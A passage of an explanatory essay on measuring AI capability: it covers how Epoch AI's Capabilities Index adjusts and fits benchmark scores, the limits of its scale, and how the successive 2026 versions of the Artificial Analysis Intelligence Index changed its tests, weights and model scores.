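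Some corrections happen before the fit. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports that 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3, contained errors. Epoch AI therefore treats 57% as the highest possible score, so a raw score of 40% becomes about 70%.

Epoch AI also takes each model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort and hosting company. This is a reasonable way to measure the most a model can do, since running it at low effort shouldn't make it look weak. But the highest scores may come from different settings on different benchmarks, so the index can reflect performance that no single configuration would match.

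The highest of several noisy scores is also too high on average. If four settings are equally good and each score has a standard deviation of three points, the best of the four will on average be about three points above the true value. Near a score of 50%, with a slope of 0.1, this error adds 1.2 ECI points. Adding benchmarks doesn't remove the error, because it raises the score on each of them. A model with only one published setting isn't affected.

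### The size of a point

The ECI is easier to interpret as a ranking than as a quantity. Epoch AI describes an ECI value on its own as an abstract number and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues suggest judging the gap between two models by comparing it with a familiar gap. On their scale, GPT-5 was 1.05 units above GPT-4, and o1-mini at high effort was 0.56 units above GPT-4, or about half as far.

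They also compared capability with the time horizons published by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and each doubling of the time horizon corresponded to a capability gain of 0.19 units. This was good evidence that the scale measures more than performance on the benchmarks used to build it. METR's time horizons are now one of the 59 inputs to the ECI, so they no longer provide the same independent check on the index.

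Benchmark scores have no natural unit. A model that goes from 30% to 40% has answered another tenth of the questions, but the size of that gain depends on how many easy and hard questions the benchmark's makers included. With more questions near the model's level, the same improvement would have produced a bigger gain. *General capability*, an essay on this problem, argues that a measure of AI capability should at least be an interval scale, on which a step has the same size everywhere. Degrees Celsius are the standard example, because going from 1 to 2 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 2 to 3. Nobody can say that progress has sped up without such a scale.

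Item response theory appears to supply such a scale. Ten ECI points multiply the odds of success by 2.7 on any benchmark with a slope of 0.1, wherever on the scale they fall. But this regularity comes from the choice of a logistic curve. Replace each capability and difficulty with

$$X_m = e^{C_m/10} \qquad\qquad X_b = e^{D_b/10}$$

and, for a slope of 0.1, the expected score becomes

$$p_{m,b} = \frac{X_m}{X_m + X_b}$$

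The new formula gives the same expected score for every model and benchmark, so no set of scores could show which of the two scales is right. If three models released a year apart have capabilities of 130, 140 and 150, progress is steady on the first scale. On the second, they are at 1, 2.7 and 7.4 relative to the earliest model, and progress is accelerating. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. That rate is useful for comparing periods on the same scale, but it doesn't prove that ability grows in a straight line.

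The order of the models is the same on both scales, and in practice the order is also more stable than the distances between models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated the capability of AI models with a similar method to measure how fast the price of AI falls at constant quality. When Zhu removed benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the new ranking agreed with the old one at 0.998, where 1 would be identical. But the estimated rate of price decline, 0.73 log points a year, changed by 0.49, about two thirds, because the price index uses the distances between models, and those had changed.

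Adding benchmarks can also change ECI values. The list has grown from 38 benchmarks in the 2025 paper to 59, and each new fit keeps the scores of the two anchor models fixed while the other models' scores may change.

### Artificial Analysis's changing index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average, deals with new tests differently. The company chooses the weights itself and publishes them, and when tests become too easy it replaces them. The current version, 5.0.1, has these weights:

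| Category | Evaluation | What models do | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Projects lasting several simulated weeks | 91 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks in a command-line terminal | 66 | 10% |
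| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks in a terminal | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions | 3,000 | 10% for accuracy, 5% for avoiding false answers |
| | HLE-Diamond | Expert-level questions | 1,000 | 10% |

The average is easy to check by hand, unlike an ECI value. Raschka (2026) calculated category scores of 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 for Mistral Large 4. Their mean is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0.

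AA-Briefcase does not produce a percentage. Judges compare pairs of submissions, and a statistical model turns the results, along with pass rates on fixed criteria, into an Elo rating, the kind used for chess players. To add this to the other scores, Artificial Analysis converts it with fixed numbers:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000}, \quad \text{limited to the range 0 to 1}$$

GPT-5.5 at medium effort is fixed at a rating of 1,000, which converts to 0.25. The highest rating at the launch of version 5, 1,812, converts to 0.656 and adds 9.8 points to the index. A hundred Elo points count as much as five percentage points on FrontierCode, which has the same weight. This equivalence depends entirely on the divisor, 2,000. If the divisor were 1,000, a hundred Elo points would count as much as ten percentage points.

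A model's rating can change whenever another model joins the comparison. To keep its index stable, Artificial Analysis freezes the rating it uses in the index when it adds the model. Raschka notes that a total recomputed from current figures may not match the official total, because the published rating continues to change.

The contents of the index changed several times in 2026:

| Version | Date | Removed | Added or upgraded | Weight on private tests or answers |
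|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | Tests closer to paid work | – |
| 4.1 | 16 June | IFBench | Harder terminal, customer-service and office tasks | 20% |
| 4.2 | 4 September | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | 40% |
| 4.3 | Autumn | τ³-Bench Banking | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 45% |
| 5.0 | 27 October | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science | 60% |

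VentureBeat described the January change as a shift from tests that AI companies had long cited in their marketing to tests of work that people are paid to do. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, and GPQA Diamond because they no longer separated the leading models. In October, it gave no separate reasons for removing the last three tests, but none of them was private. Private tests make the index harder to game because developers cannot train on questions they have never seen.

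The scores of particular models show what these changes do:

| Model | Early June, before 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1.1 (August) | 4.3 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | – | 50 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | About 60 | 55 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 63 | 51 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 53 | 57 |

Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 at its launch on 9 June. The same model scored 60 a week later under version 4.1, and 50 under version 4.3, because the tests and weights had changed. Under version 4.3, the only version in the table with scores for both models, GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5 by three points. Comparing Fable 5's launch score of 64.9 with Astra's 57 under version 5.0 would make Fable 5 look well ahead.

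Subtracting a constant from all the old scores would not make them comparable with the new ones. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 both lost about five points in June, so the gap between them stayed about the same, but GPT-6 Astra gained four points between versions 4.3 and 5.0. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 10 points higher at maximum effort than at low effort under version 4.3, and 20 points higher under version 5.0. A one-point gain therefore represents a different amount of improvement in each version, even for the same model.

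A change of protocol can have a similar but smaller effect. Version 4.1.1 replaced the models that grade three of the tests and updated the tasks and grading of a fourth. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. Elo ratings also depend on the test version, even for the same kind of work. Fable 5 was rated 1,932 on GDPval-AA at its launch and 1,818 a week later, after the judges and baseline changed and agents were allowed more turns.

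Comparing scores within one version avoids these problems, but the newest version may cover few models. On 2 November, Raschka found version 5.0 scores for only 15 of the 87 gallery models that had a page on the company's site. The gallery lists version 4.3.2 scores in a separate column.

Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, which uses item response theory to compare models released years apart. In June the company said it would keep running IFBench on new models after removing it from the main index. A common scale needs results like these to link old and new tests. The Progress Index makes the same kind of assumptions as the ECI, and Artificial Analysis likewise shows each model at its highest-scoring effort setting.
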